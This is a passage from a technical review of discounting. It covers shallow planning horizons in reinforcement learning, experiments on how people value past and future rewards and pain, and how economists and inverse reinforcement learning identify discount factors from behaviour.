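The agent has to estimate this difference. Suppose its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and the true differences between such contracts average zero with a standard deviation of 0.033. Both the errors and the true differences are normally distributed. Nine-tenths of the variation in the estimates is then noise, and the best forecast of the true difference is a tenth of the estimated one. The agent should therefore multiply the estimated difference by 9.9 instead of 99 before comparing it with the bonus. A planner that takes the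 estimate at face value but uses β_p ≈ 0.908 applies the same multiplier. With nine times as much data, half of the variation is real, and the right β_p rises to 0.98 because the agent has better information about the future, even though it cares about the future just as much as before.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of policies the planner can choose from. They fix the rewards and ask which policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At β_p = 0 there is only one, provided no two actions in the same state give equally good immediate rewards, because the planner ignores where its actions lead. As β_p rises, no policy drops out of this set. With two actions and ten states, the set eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that do not randomise, provided some states offer a smaller best reward than others. A planner with more policies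 available is more likely to find one that looks good only because of accidents in the data, which statisticians call overfitting.

The proof that every policy optimal in some environment at a discount factor of 0.5 is also optimal in some environment at 0.9 uses policy-equivalence. Suppose a policy is optimal in some environment at 0.5. We can construct a new environment that stays in the same state with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before. Every policy's value in the new environment at 0.9 is five times its value in the old one at 0.5, so the same policy is optimal.

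Jiang and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss from planning with an estimated model. Let H = 1/(1 − β) and h = 1/(1 − β_p) be the two effective horizons, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the loss is at most

(H − h) + 2h²c,

where c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead. The second is the cost of the estimation error, and it contains h² because a mistake about the next state matters more when future values are large and because the planner repeats the mistake at every step.

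If c did not depend on h, the limit would be lowest at h = 1/(4c), so the best horizon would grow with the square root of the amount of data. The table applies this to ten states and two actions at β = 0.99, counting all 1,024 policies and requiring the limit to hold with 95 per cent probability.

| Observations per state and action | Best horizon h | β_p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.90 |
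| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 0.99 |

The result is useful for showing that β_p should rise with the number of observations, but these figures are far too cautious to use as settings. With 10,000 observations, the limit on the loss is still about 95 when the largest possible loss is 100. Under the formula, a planner with fewer than about 110 observations would also ignore the future completely, but in simulations with 2 to 20 observations, intermediate values of β_p did best.

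The main experiment used 1,000 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and β = 0.99. For each problem, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with values of β_p from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true problem. The average best β_p was well below 0.99 at every size and rose with the amount of data. No single value worked well at every size, because small values did badly with plentiful data and large values did badly with scarce data. Choosing β_p by cross-validation, which tests each candidate policy on data held back from planning, performed nearly as well as the best fixed value at each size.

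The same pattern appears when the planner has an accurate model but can explore only part of it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a search method that simulates possible futures from the current state, on a standard planning problem called RockSample. They varied the search depth, up to 20 steps, and the number of simulated futures. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

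### A low discount factor as a penalty on large values

Jiang and colleagues studied planners that first estimate a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, examined programs that learn values directly from prediction errors. They found that lowering the discount factor has exactly the same effect as adding a penalty on large value estimates. The prediction error at the lower factor is

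r + β_pV(s′) − V(s) = (β_p/β) [(β/β_p)r + βV(s′) − V(s) − ((β − β_p)/β_p)V(s)].

When β = 0.99 and β_p = 0.9, a program that learns with the lower factor behaves like one that uses 0.99 but multiplies its rewards by 1.1 and divides its learning rate by 1.1. At each update, the equivalent program also pulls its current estimate towards zero by a tenth of the estimate times the reduced learning rate. This pull is similar to the penalties that statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise, a practice called regularisation. In the contract example, the smaller β_p also works by shrinking an estimate.

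The program applies the penalty only to states that it visits, so the penalty has little effect on rarely visited states. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low discount factor to help less when the data cover the states unevenly. They confirmed this on random 4 × 4 grids, averaging over 1,000 problems. A low factor reduced the error most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the starting state influenced later states for a long time, so that a short run covered only part of the grid. A standard penalty on the size of the program's parameters worked about as well as a low factor.

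Amit and colleagues also trained agents to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They gave the agents at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted total reward. A discount factor of about 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps. Lower factors were generally better with fewer steps, but results varied so much between tasks that Amit and colleagues recommend trying several values on each one.

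### What a short horizon costs

A planner that looks less far ahead loses little if its actions have little effect on what happens next. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, made this precise for accurate models. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, build on their limit:

loss ≤ (d/2) K (β* − β_p) / [(1 − β*)(1 − β*(1 − d/2))].

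β* is the threshold above which the best policy no longer changes, and K is the largest difference in value between two states when the agent plans with β_p. The number d measures how much the choice of action can alter the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no effect to 2 for complete control. Take β* = 0.9, β_p = 0.5 and K = 1. The limit is 4 at d = 2, about 2.1 at d = 0.2 and 0 at d = 0. A website whose recommendations today do not affect what visitors want tomorrow can therefore choose each one by its immediate result.

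Lefebvre and Durand argue that an agent with poor information about the current state is in a similar position, because it has less control over what it will observe next. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The threshold β* tended to fall as they merged more states. An agent that cannot distinguish any states loses nothing by planning with β_p = 0, because its actions don't change what it observes later.

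They then trained 150 agents with PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With clean sensors, agents with a discount factor of 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a smaller factor could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. This fits their theory, but noisy sensors also make values harder to estimate, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

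### Long tasks with rare rewards

Recent work describes several cases in which a low discount factor does harm. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values both information and reward with one that values only reward, on tasks where an agent should make several observations before it acts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two planners behaved identically on the two harder tasks, because the benefit of the later observations was too far ahead to affect their choices. With a factor of 0.99, the planner that values information had a higher success rate on both, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

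*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that all the agents it tested did poorly with a discount factor of 0.99 on long tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves two cubes and rewards are rare. Raising the factor to 0.999 helped them all. A goal 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066 at 0.99 and 0.61 at 0.999. If the goal were the only reward and value estimates were perfect, the smaller weight would be harmless, because shorter routes would still have higher values than longer ones. But learned estimates contain errors that can easily hide differences between such small values. Estimation error is therefore a reason to avoid a low factor in these tasks, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it was a reason to use one.

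*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) likewise considers a reduced factor unworkable for distant goals with sparse rewards, but notes that a high factor causes other problems, such as errors that build up as the program bases estimates on other estimates. Some recent methods therefore keep the factor high and reduce the number of decisions between the agent and its goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found the same trade-off in a program that learns to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm as the search runs. Larger factors helped the program plan over long horizons but made learning less stable.

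### A different horizon in each state

A single discount factor for the whole task has to suit both states where predictions are reliable and states where they are not. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) set the planning horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around that state. Wang and colleagues' AdaGamma trains a small neural network to choose a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state, giving effective horizons of 10 to 1,000 steps.

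If this network is rewarded for small prediction errors, it can reduce them by lowering the discount factor, which makes the target depend less on uncertain later values. In one test, the network trained this way gave almost the same factor everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 across states. Wang and colleagues instead compare the one-step estimate with the rewards over several steps, discounted at a reference factor that the network cannot directly change. With this method, the standard deviation rose to 0.022.

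On a simulated humanoid, the average reward was 6,908 with AdaGamma and 5,371 with a fixed discount factor. Another adaptive method reached 6,606, so most of the gain does not depend on AdaGamma's particular training rule. In a navigation task with hazards, AdaGamma reduced the average safety cost from 52.5 (standard deviation 40.8) to 29.4 (standard deviation 18.6), but the large deviations make that result less certain. AdaGamma also outperformed a fixed factor in a four-week trial on a live recommendation system at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company.

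If AdaGamma uses a factor of 0.9 in one state and 0.999 in another, the difference reflects how far the program can trust its estimates from each state. With more experience, the same agent with the same goal could need different factors. In Pitis's theory, by contrast, a discount that varies between states is part of the agent's preferences.

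## How memory and discounting are linked in people

Dohmen and Trivedi's model has separate factors for the future and the past, so a modeller can change each independently. In people, the two may depend on each other. Someone who remembers little of the past may also imagine little of the future, or may forget to collect what they are owed. Psychologists and economists have looked for such links by asking people about hypothetical payments and operations, and by studying patients with memory loss.

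### Money in the past

Discounting experiments usually offer a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. In 2006, Richard Yi, Kirstin Gatchalian and Warren Bickel instead asked people whether they would rather have received a smaller sum recently or a larger sum longer ago. People valued the larger sum less the longer ago it was received, and a hyperbola, x/(1 + kt) for a sum x received t days ago, fitted their answers better than an exponential curve. With k = 0.01, for example, $1,000 received a year ago is worth about the same as $215 received now.

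Bickel, Yi and colleagues found that smokers discounted both past and future sums more steeply than non-smokers (*Cigarette smokers discount past and future rewards symmetrically and more than controls*, 2008). This makes it harder to treat discounting as simply impatience, since people don't have to wait for money they have already received.

People who discount the future steeply also tend to discount the past steeply, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes. Koffarnus and Bickel (2014), in *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task*, found the same correlation with a test that takes less than a minute. One possible reason is that uncertainty shortens both the future a person considers and the past they retrieve. But the same people answered similar questions about similar sums for the past and the future, so a habit such as always looking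 at the larger number would also produce a correlation.

Choices about hypothetical past money are a weak test of fading memory because nobody received the money, so there is no memory of it to fade. Interest also makes older payments worth more. If someone received $100 two years ago and saved it at 5 per cent, it would now be about $110, so a careful saver should prefer it to $100 today. Experimenters also can't check the answers against real payments, because they can't pay someone in the past. They can make this check for future rewards. *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* reports that hypothetical and real rewards give correlated discount rates, with lower rates for hypothetical ones, while *I want to media multitask and I want to do it now* cites studies that found no significant difference.

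It is also unclear what the curve measures. It describes depreciation if people consider how much of an old gift would still be left today, or forgetting if they consider how well they would remember it. Either would correspond to the retention factor μ or to a forgetting curve m(j), and neither would measure β. Even a hyperbolic m(j) leaves the best policy unchanged in the endless discounted problem.

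In 2008, Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people what they should earn for five hours of tedious data entry. People who imagined doing the work a month from now asked for about $125, and people who imagined having done it a month ago asked for about $62. The gap disappeared when each person judged both cases, which suggests that they saw no good reason for it. The comparison also can't measure a rate of decay, because it used only one distance, a month. People would give the same answers if they halved the value of everything past and then let it fade no further.

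In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate (2022) asked 67 people to choose between pairs of payments and to consider how each would have changed their lives. In 64 of the pairs, a past and a future payment were the same size and equally distant from the present. The amounts ranged from $11 to $1 million and the distances from a week to two years.

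Across all pairs of a past and a future payment, people chose the future one 59 per cent of the time. In the matched pairs, about half chose the past payment when it was $11, but about 36 per cent did when it was $1 million. The share choosing the past payment also rose with distance in time, from about 39 per cent at a week to 47 per cent at two years.

Kvam and colleagues interpret this as a reversal that hyperbolic discounting cannot explain. If the discount rate is k_f for the future and k_p for the past, the two payments are worth x/(1 + k_f t) and x/(1 + k_p t), so the payment in the direction with the lower rate is worth more at every amount and every distance. But the past never attracted more than 54 per cent of choices (36 of 67 people) in any matched pair. Hyperbolic discounting with some randomness in the choices also predicts a nearly even split when little money is at stake.

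The comparison of 18 fitted models is stronger evidence. In the best model, people compare amounts with each other and delays with each other, and they respond differently to past and future amounts. If that model is right, no single retention factor can describe how people value past money, because a retention factor applies equally to every amount.

### Pain that nobody will remember

Derek Parfit devised the thought experiment behind most research on attitudes to past pain. A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether they had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Either operation is extremely painful, and a drug given afterwards removes the memory of it. Parfit expected people to hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday. Philosophers call this preference future bias, and some hold that it is absolute, meaning that people give past pain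 no weight.

Whether people prefer a pain to be in the past can depend on whether they will remember it. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies by the same group. In the 2020 study, which didn't mention memory loss to participants, adults preferred a pain to be past rather than future, but typically gave up this preference as soon as the past held more pain. In the 2022 study, participants chose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. Most hoped for the ten past events if they would never remember them, but participants had no clear preference if the memories were about to return.

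Those choices varied the date of the pain as well as the memory of it, so Shardlow and colleagues kept the date the same for both options. They asked 325 adults to imagine a disease with two forms. One required an hour of intensely painful treatment that the patient would later remember, and the other required ten hours that the patient would never remember. Some participants imagined that the treatment lay ahead. Others imagined that it was over but that they couldn't yet recall which treatment they had received. The table shows the share who preferred the ten forgotten hours.

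| | Asked what news they hoped for | Asked which patient they would rather be |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the future | 14% | 10% |
| Treatment in the past | 41% | 27% |

People's choices can be compared with those of an agent that maximises Dohmen and Trivedi's discounted sum. Suppose each treatment counts as a single reward, −10 for the forgotten hours and −1 for the remembered hour. Before the treatment, the forgotten hours contribute −10 and the remembered hour −1/(1 − βμ), so the agent prefers to forget only if βμ is above 0.9. After the treatment, the forgotten hours contribute nothing, while the remembered hour still lowers every later evaluation, so the agent would hope for the forgotten hours at any positive β and μ. People's preferences also shifted towards the forgotten hours once the treatment was over, but most people still preferred the single hour. They seem to have given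 weight to past pain whether or not they would remember it.

A second experiment measured that weight more closely. Of 89 adults who imagined a past treatment, 47 per cent hoped for the remembered hour, 33 per cent hoped for the ten forgotten hours, and 20 per cent had no preference. Participants then said how long their preferred treatment would have to last before they switched. Suppose each past hour of pain has disvalue p, and remembering the one-hour treatment adds disvalue m. For someone who hopes for the ten forgotten hours, m is above 9p. About 60 per cent of this group switched by the time the forgotten treatment reached 25 hours, so their m is at most 24p. About a quarter of the group, or some 8 per cent of the whole sample, never switched, even at 100 hours, and they are the participants most likely to have absolute future bias.

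About a quarter of those who chose the remembered hour refused ever to switch. They still preferred to remember the pain when both treatments lasted ten hours and differed only in memory. For them m would have to be negative, which a retention factor can't represent because it only determines how much of a pain's negative value remains. Six of the 42 people who chose the remembered hour said their main reason was that they preferred not to forget parts of their lives. Among the 29 who chose the forgotten hours, ten said that pain they couldn't remember had in some sense not happened to them.

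The answers about future treatment are harder to interpret. Few people chose ten extra-long hours to avoid a bad memory, which may mean that they neglect memories they don't yet have. If so, that is a problem for Ray, Vellodi and Wang's model, in which a saver plans around how a later self will look back. But a longer treatment also causes more dread beforehand, and the experiment does not separate dread from the pain itself.

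### Dread against memory

Dread may instead explain future bias. If dreading a pain beforehand is worse than remembering it afterwards, someone who gives pains equal weight at every date still has a reason to prefer that a pain be in the past. That preference would involve no discounting of the past and would be easy to defend as rational.

*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tested this explanation in four experiments with about 3,200 adults in total. Participants imagined recovering from an illness without knowing whether they had taken ten doses of medicine the week before or would take one dose soon. The medicine tasted either very pleasant or very unpleasant. If bad memories affect people's preferences, more participants should hope they had already taken the ten unpleasant doses when they would never remember them.

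When the medicine tasted like each participant's most disliked food, 60 per cent hoped for the ten past doses if the memory loss was permanent and 54 per cent if it was temporary, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With an unspecified bad taste, the figures were 57 and 45 per cent, and the paper found an effect. Its discussion says this effect went against the prediction, but the percentages go in the predicted direction. The results for pleasant tastes did not support the prediction.

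Anticipation had no detectable effect on future bias. With the disliked food, 62 per cent of participants hoped for the past doses when the story encouraged them to think about the taste, and 59 per cent did when it discouraged them. With the unspecified taste, the figures were 54 and 59 per cent.

This is weak evidence against dread, because an instruction in a story may hardly change how much a person imagines. A nasty taste may also leave too mild a memory to matter, whereas the 2022 study used painful injections and operations. The 2022 study also offered no neutral answer, which about a quarter to a third of people chose in these experiments, even for unpleasant tastes. Together the studies suggest that memory affects what some people say about severe pain, but not that it explains future bias in general. Children as young as four prefer pain to be in the past, and they are unlikely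 to be working out how bad future memories would be, though a less deliberate process could have the same result.

The main rival explanation is that people imagine future events with more emotion than past ones and pay more attention to them. People would then give past events less weight because they imagine them less vividly when asked about them. A modeller who used a retention factor for this would miss the possibility that a vivid description could restore much of the lost weight.

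### Searching for the future

A limited mind might also discount the future because it has trouble finding or judging future rewards. Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish proposed in 2012 that people judge the value of a future reward by searching for it in their imagination, and that they value it more if they find it easily.

In a simplified version, the search has a 10 per cent chance of failing for each week of delay. It finds a reward four weeks ahead 66 per cent of the time and one 20 weeks ahead 12 per cent of the time. A constant hazard of 10 per cent a week would give the same weights, even though the reward itself is not at risk here. If the chance of failure varies between searches, the average weight falls more slowly at long delays, as it does when a hazard is unknown.

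On this account, β describes how well a person searches, so anything that makes a reward easier to find should reduce discounting. This might include a larger sum, a vivid cue or better working memory. *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking* describes a brain network that uses memory to represent future outcomes, and reports that conditions influencing this network are associated with lower discount rates. In 2011, Bickel and colleagues found that working-memory training reduced discounting among 27 people in treatment for stimulant use. But cues and training can also change mood, attention or motivation, so a lower discount rate afterwards does not show that the search improved.

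Two other studies give less support for a link. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, found no relationship among 168 people between discount rates and how much people plan with a mental model of a task. *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults* found that people with more vivid, detailed memories discounted less, but that recalling memories just before a choice did not change how much they discounted. The correlation may therefore come from something that affects both memory and discounting, such as the health of the brain regions involved.

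*A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* makes the forward weight depend explicitly on the past. A person estimates their average reward rate, a, from a window of past experience of length T. A reward r at delay t then has the weight

D = (1 − at/r)/(1 + t/T).

Suppose r = 100, a = 1 per day and the delay is 20 days. The weight is 0.27 if the window T covers 10 days and 0.67 if it covers 100, so the formula predicts that people who take more of the past into account are more patient. T measures how much experience a person uses for an estimate, whereas Dohmen and Trivedi's retention factor measures how much of a past reward they still enjoy. The formula represents one theory, and a correlation between memory and patience would also fit several others.

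### Noisy forecasts

In *Myopia and Discounting*, first circulated in 2017, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson derive a hyperbolic discount curve for a person who is not impatient, faces no hazard and forgets nothing. The curve arises because this person sees distant rewards less clearly than near ones.

Let u be the true value of a reward t steps ahead. Before considering a particular reward, the person expects its value to be zero on average, with variance σ_u². They then form a forecast s, which equals u plus an error. The error averages zero, and its variance, σ_ε²t, grows in proportion to the distance. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of u is the forecast multiplied by the share of its variance that is real:

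E[u | s] = s × σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = s/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

Since s equals u on average, the person values a reward truly worth u at u/(1 + αt) on average. If the error for a reward one step away has a third of the standard deviation of the rewards, α is 1/9, and a reward nine steps away is valued at half its true worth on average. The example of the two contracts used the same shrinkage of a noisy estimate to justify a lower planning factor.

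Such a person can plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller, earlier one, as a hyperbolic discounter does. But this person regards the later judgement as better informed, so unlike Strotz's foresighted discounter, they have no reason to bind themselves in advance. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by offering them a binding commitment, but not by the shape of their discount curves.

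The value a person places on a delayed reward also depends on their starting expectation. Suppose they expect rewards to be worth 50 on average instead of zero. If αt = 1, they value a reward truly worth 20 at an average of 35, halfway between 20 and 50. The delay has raised the value they place on a poor reward, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do to a positive reward. This effect is hard to look for in an experiment with stated sums of money, because the person doesn't need to forecast the amount. Any noise would have to be in their forecast of what the money will be worth to them when it comes.

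### Forgetting to collect

People also lose future rewards because they forget to claim them. If someone who remembers a claim this month still remembers it next month with probability q, a reward t months away has weight q^t. Because this forgetting happens before the reward arrives, it acts on the forward weight, lowering the effective β and leaving μ unchanged.

In *Forgetting We Forget* (2011), Keith Ericson tested how well people foresee their own forgetting. Students chose between a smaller payment that would arrive automatically and a larger one that they would have to remember to claim about six months later. Their choices implied an expected claim rate of 76 per cent, but only 53 per cent claimed the money. If the monthly rate of forgetting is constant, the expected rate gives a q of about 0.96 and the actual rate gives about 0.90. Anyone who inferred the risk of forgetting from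 the students' choices would therefore have underestimated it. The experiment measured only one delay, so it can't show whether forgetting is exponential.

In a 2017 model, Ericson combined forgetting with a bias towards the present. A forgetful person without this bias can set a simple reminder, but a procrastinator may put off setting one. A better memory can even make the procrastinator worse off, because knowing they might forget a task gives them a reason to do it today. Someone who leaves a payment unclaimed may have forgotten it or kept postponing, so estimates of impatience that ignore forgetting can be wrong.

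In 2015, Johannes Haushofer modelled the effort of remembering instead of the risk of forgetting. Suppose a person has no time preference, but keeping track of any future payment has a fixed cost of 5. A future gain of 10 is then worth 5, and a future gain of 100 is worth 95. The person appears to discount small sums far more than large ones, a common result in experiments. A future bill of 10 costs them 15, so they prefer to pay it now. Ordinary impatience would make them delay it. Choices about bills can therefore distinguish a cost of keeping track from a discount factor below 1, even if choices about gains are consistent with both.

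### Discounting without episodic memory

If people need to remember their own past to value the future, someone without such memories should discount very steeply or choose erratically. Donna Kwan and colleagues tested this in 2012 with K.C., a man who had lost his episodic memory (the memory of personally experienced events) after a motorcycle accident and couldn't imagine future experiences either. They asked him to choose between smaller immediate sums and larger delayed ones.

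K.C. discounted future money systematically, and his discount rate and consistency were within the range of people without brain damage. He couldn't describe how he would use the money or explain why he chose the larger delayed sums. In a 2013 study of more people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories, Kwan and colleagues again found that discounting could persist after the loss of episodic memory.

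In the terms of the formal model, K.C. kept almost nothing of his past experiences but had an ordinary β, which is good evidence that β can be normal without such memory. His case does not rule out an effect of memory on β in people who can use it, because K.C. still knew general facts about money and time, and the normal range of discount rates is wide enough to hide a moderate change. A weaker form of the search account could also still be true if people can find a future reward through general knowledge without imagining themselves receiving it.

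Vivid cues provide a more specific test, because they are supposed to work by helping people imagine their own future. Two 2015 studies tested such cues in people with amnesia and got conflicting results. Kwan and colleagues found that reminders of personal future events could reduce discounting even in people who had trouble imagining such events. Daniela Palombo and colleagues found that imagining the future made healthy people more patient but not people with amnesia, although the two groups otherwise discounted similarly.

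## What the choice of reading changes for modelling agents

People who want to predict, assist or judge an agent usually start from its past choices. In an endless process with a constant β, the same choices could come from an impatient agent, an agent at constant risk of termination, or an agent whose assets also fade. These agents behave differently once circumstances change. Often the choices do not even determine the value of β.

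### Why choices may not determine β

Suppose an observer sees the used-car buyer go to market 2 on every trip, and knows that a car from market 1 is worth 8 to the buyer but not what a car from market 2 is worth. The buyer might have β = 0.9 and value cars from market 2 at 13, or have β = 0.5 and value them at 20. If the daily chance of finding a car in market 2 falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the first buyer switches to market 1, which is worth 37.9 against 34.4 for market 2. The second buyer stays with market 2, which is worth 6.7 against 5.3 for market 1.

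Economists usually assume that tastes vary at random, so a person chooses the better option more often but not always. The frequencies then reveal how much better it is. Take a subscriber who keeps a streaming service with probability 0.9 each month and can never return after cancelling. Under the usual assumption about random tastes, the log odds of keeping it are

ln(0.9/0.1) = u + β × 2.30.

Here u is the average benefit of this month's service compared with cancelling. The number 2.30, which is −ln(0.1), is the value of being able to choose again next month. The left side is 2.20, and every β has a u that fits:

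| β | u |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | −0.08 |

With β = 0, the subscriber likes the service and ignores next month, while with β = 0.99 they slightly dislike it on average but keep it because they may want it later.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that for any discount factor β with 0 ≤ β < 1, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. These utilities are unique once the analyst fixes the utility of one reference option. Abbring and Daljord restate this result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). With two actions, each state supplies one choice probability and adds one unknown utility, so the choice probabilities cannot also determine β. Many researchers therefore assume a value such as 0.95.

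### Variation that reveals β

To estimate β, an analyst needs something that changes the future but not the benefit of the current choice. Suppose the streaming service announces that its most popular series will leave next month, and subscribers who hear this will keep the service next month with probability 0.5. The value of choosing again falls from 2.30 to 0.69. This month's programmes don't change, so any extra cancellations this month come from concern about the future. The share who keep the service this month stays at 90 per cent if β = 0, but falls to 80 per cent if β = 0.5 and to 68 per cent if β = 0.9.

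Economists call the assumption that the current benefit is unchanged an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord prove that it gives a single β in problems like this one, where one option ends the process, provided that the value of the future differs between the two situations. In other problems it may leave several candidates; in one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the same data fit both β = 0.34 and β = 0.95. This can happen because β affects both how much the agent cares about the next step and how much the situations differ in value from then on, so a low β with a large difference can produce the same response as a high β with a small one.

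Magnac and Thesmar's restriction gives β = 0.31 for the same data and never leaves more than one candidate value. But it requires two situations to have the same sum of current utility and the value of particular later choices. Abbring and Daljord consider this hard to check in practice, and point out that applied papers often cite the result as if it concerned current utility alone.

Medicare Part D, the American public insurance programme for prescription drugs, provides a real case. In the data that Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead cuts back before reaching $2,510, while one who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching it. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to a patient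 at two spending levels below $2,510. This is plausible, but someone who has already spent more may be sicker and need the drug more.

Present bias adds a second unknown. A common model weights successive periods by 1, bβ, bβ², bβ³ and so on, where a factor b below 1 reduces the weight of every period after the first. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that an analyst needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify both factors. A choice in the second of three periods reveals only the product bβ, because only one period follows. A product of 0.63 could mean b = 0.7 and β = 0.9, or the reverse. A choice in the first period adds information because it also involves the trade-off between the second and third.

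Even a precise estimate of β does not show whether the subscriber is impatient, expects to move away or expects to forget about the service.

### Inferring rewards with the wrong β

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Most of these models assume exponential discounting, although experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically. This mismatch may be harmless if the program only has to imitate someone, but not if it has to find out what the person wants.

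Many sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour even if the behavioural model is right. One way to construct them is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole discounted path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they do not affect how policies rank.

These terms cancel only at the β used to construct them. Suppose a program assumes β = 0.9 and sets Φ = 100 for a garage and 0 everywhere else. This adds 90 for entering the garage, −10 for each further step there and −100 for leaving. A one-step visit adds 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the program cannot determine from behaviour whether the terms belong in the rewards. If the person's real β is 0.99, the same visit adds 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −9, and entering and staying forever adds −900. A program that kept the terms would then infer that the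 person dislikes the garage, or likes it if Φ were −100, though the person may be indifferent to it.

A small mistake in β can have the same effect. If the real β is 0.91, a one-step visit adds −0.01Φ, which is −100 when Φ is 10,000. This helps explain a result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to a given error if the inferred rewards always stay within a set distance of the true ones, using a measure that puts policy-equivalent rewards at distance zero. They analyse several kinds of error, including a wrong discount rate, and conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

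This is a worst-case result. A program that favours small rewards would not choose Φ = 10,000, and one told that only the goal has a reward could not add these terms. In experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but better models reduced them. Learning the behavioural model and the rewards together does not fully solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation of one data set always allows some badly wrong answers. Observing the same person in several environments can narrow the possibilities, much as the streaming announcement does for β.

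### Predicting what an agent will do next

Consider four agents that make the same choices in an endless process with β = 0.9:

- The impatient agent has a time preference of 0.9 and faces no hazard.
- The exposed agent has no time preference, but its process has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step.
- The agent with fading memory is as impatient as the first, and at every step it values all its past rewards with a retention factor of μ = 0.5.
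- The forgetful claimant has no time preference and faces no hazard, but at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of forgetting a reward it has yet to collect.

The table gives the smallest reward at step 3 that each agent would accept instead of 10 at step 1. The last column shows the largest share of every reward that each agent would give up to halve any hazard it faces.

| Agent | Original situation | Hazard halved | Certain end after step 3 | Perfect records | Would give up to halve the hazard |
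|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | Nothing |
| Exposed | 12.3 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 50% |
| Fading memory | 12.3 | 12.3 | 20.4 | 12.3 | Nothing |
| Forgetful claimant | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10 | Nothing |

In the original situation, two steps of delay multiply a reward by 0.9² = 0.81, so a delayed reward must be about 10/0.81 ≈ 12.3 to match an undelayed reward of 10. For the agent with fading memory, retention multiplies both rewards by the same constant.

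If the hazard is halved, the exposed agent survives each step with probability 0.95, so it accepts 10/0.95² ≈ 11.1. Nothing changes for the other agents because they face no hazard.

If the task is certain to end after step 3, the weights on rewards up to then stay the same for three of the agents. The agent with fading memory values the first reward three times, for a total weight of 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.6525, but values the last reward only once, at 0.81. It therefore needs a last reward of 10 × 1.6525/0.81 ≈ 20.4 to match a first reward of 10. If only the final value counted, it would need 2.5, because the first reward would have faded to a quarter. The exposed agent's weights also change if the known end replaces its hazard instead of being added to it. They all become 1, and the agent accepts a last reward of 10.

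A reminder removes the forgetful claimant's only reason to prefer an early reward. Perfect records raise μ to 1 for the agent with fading memory. In the endless process, this does not change its choices between rewards, although it would give up some reward to have the records. If the process is certain to end after step 3, records would raise the reward it needs from 20.4 to 33.5, or from 2.5 to 10 if only the final value counts.

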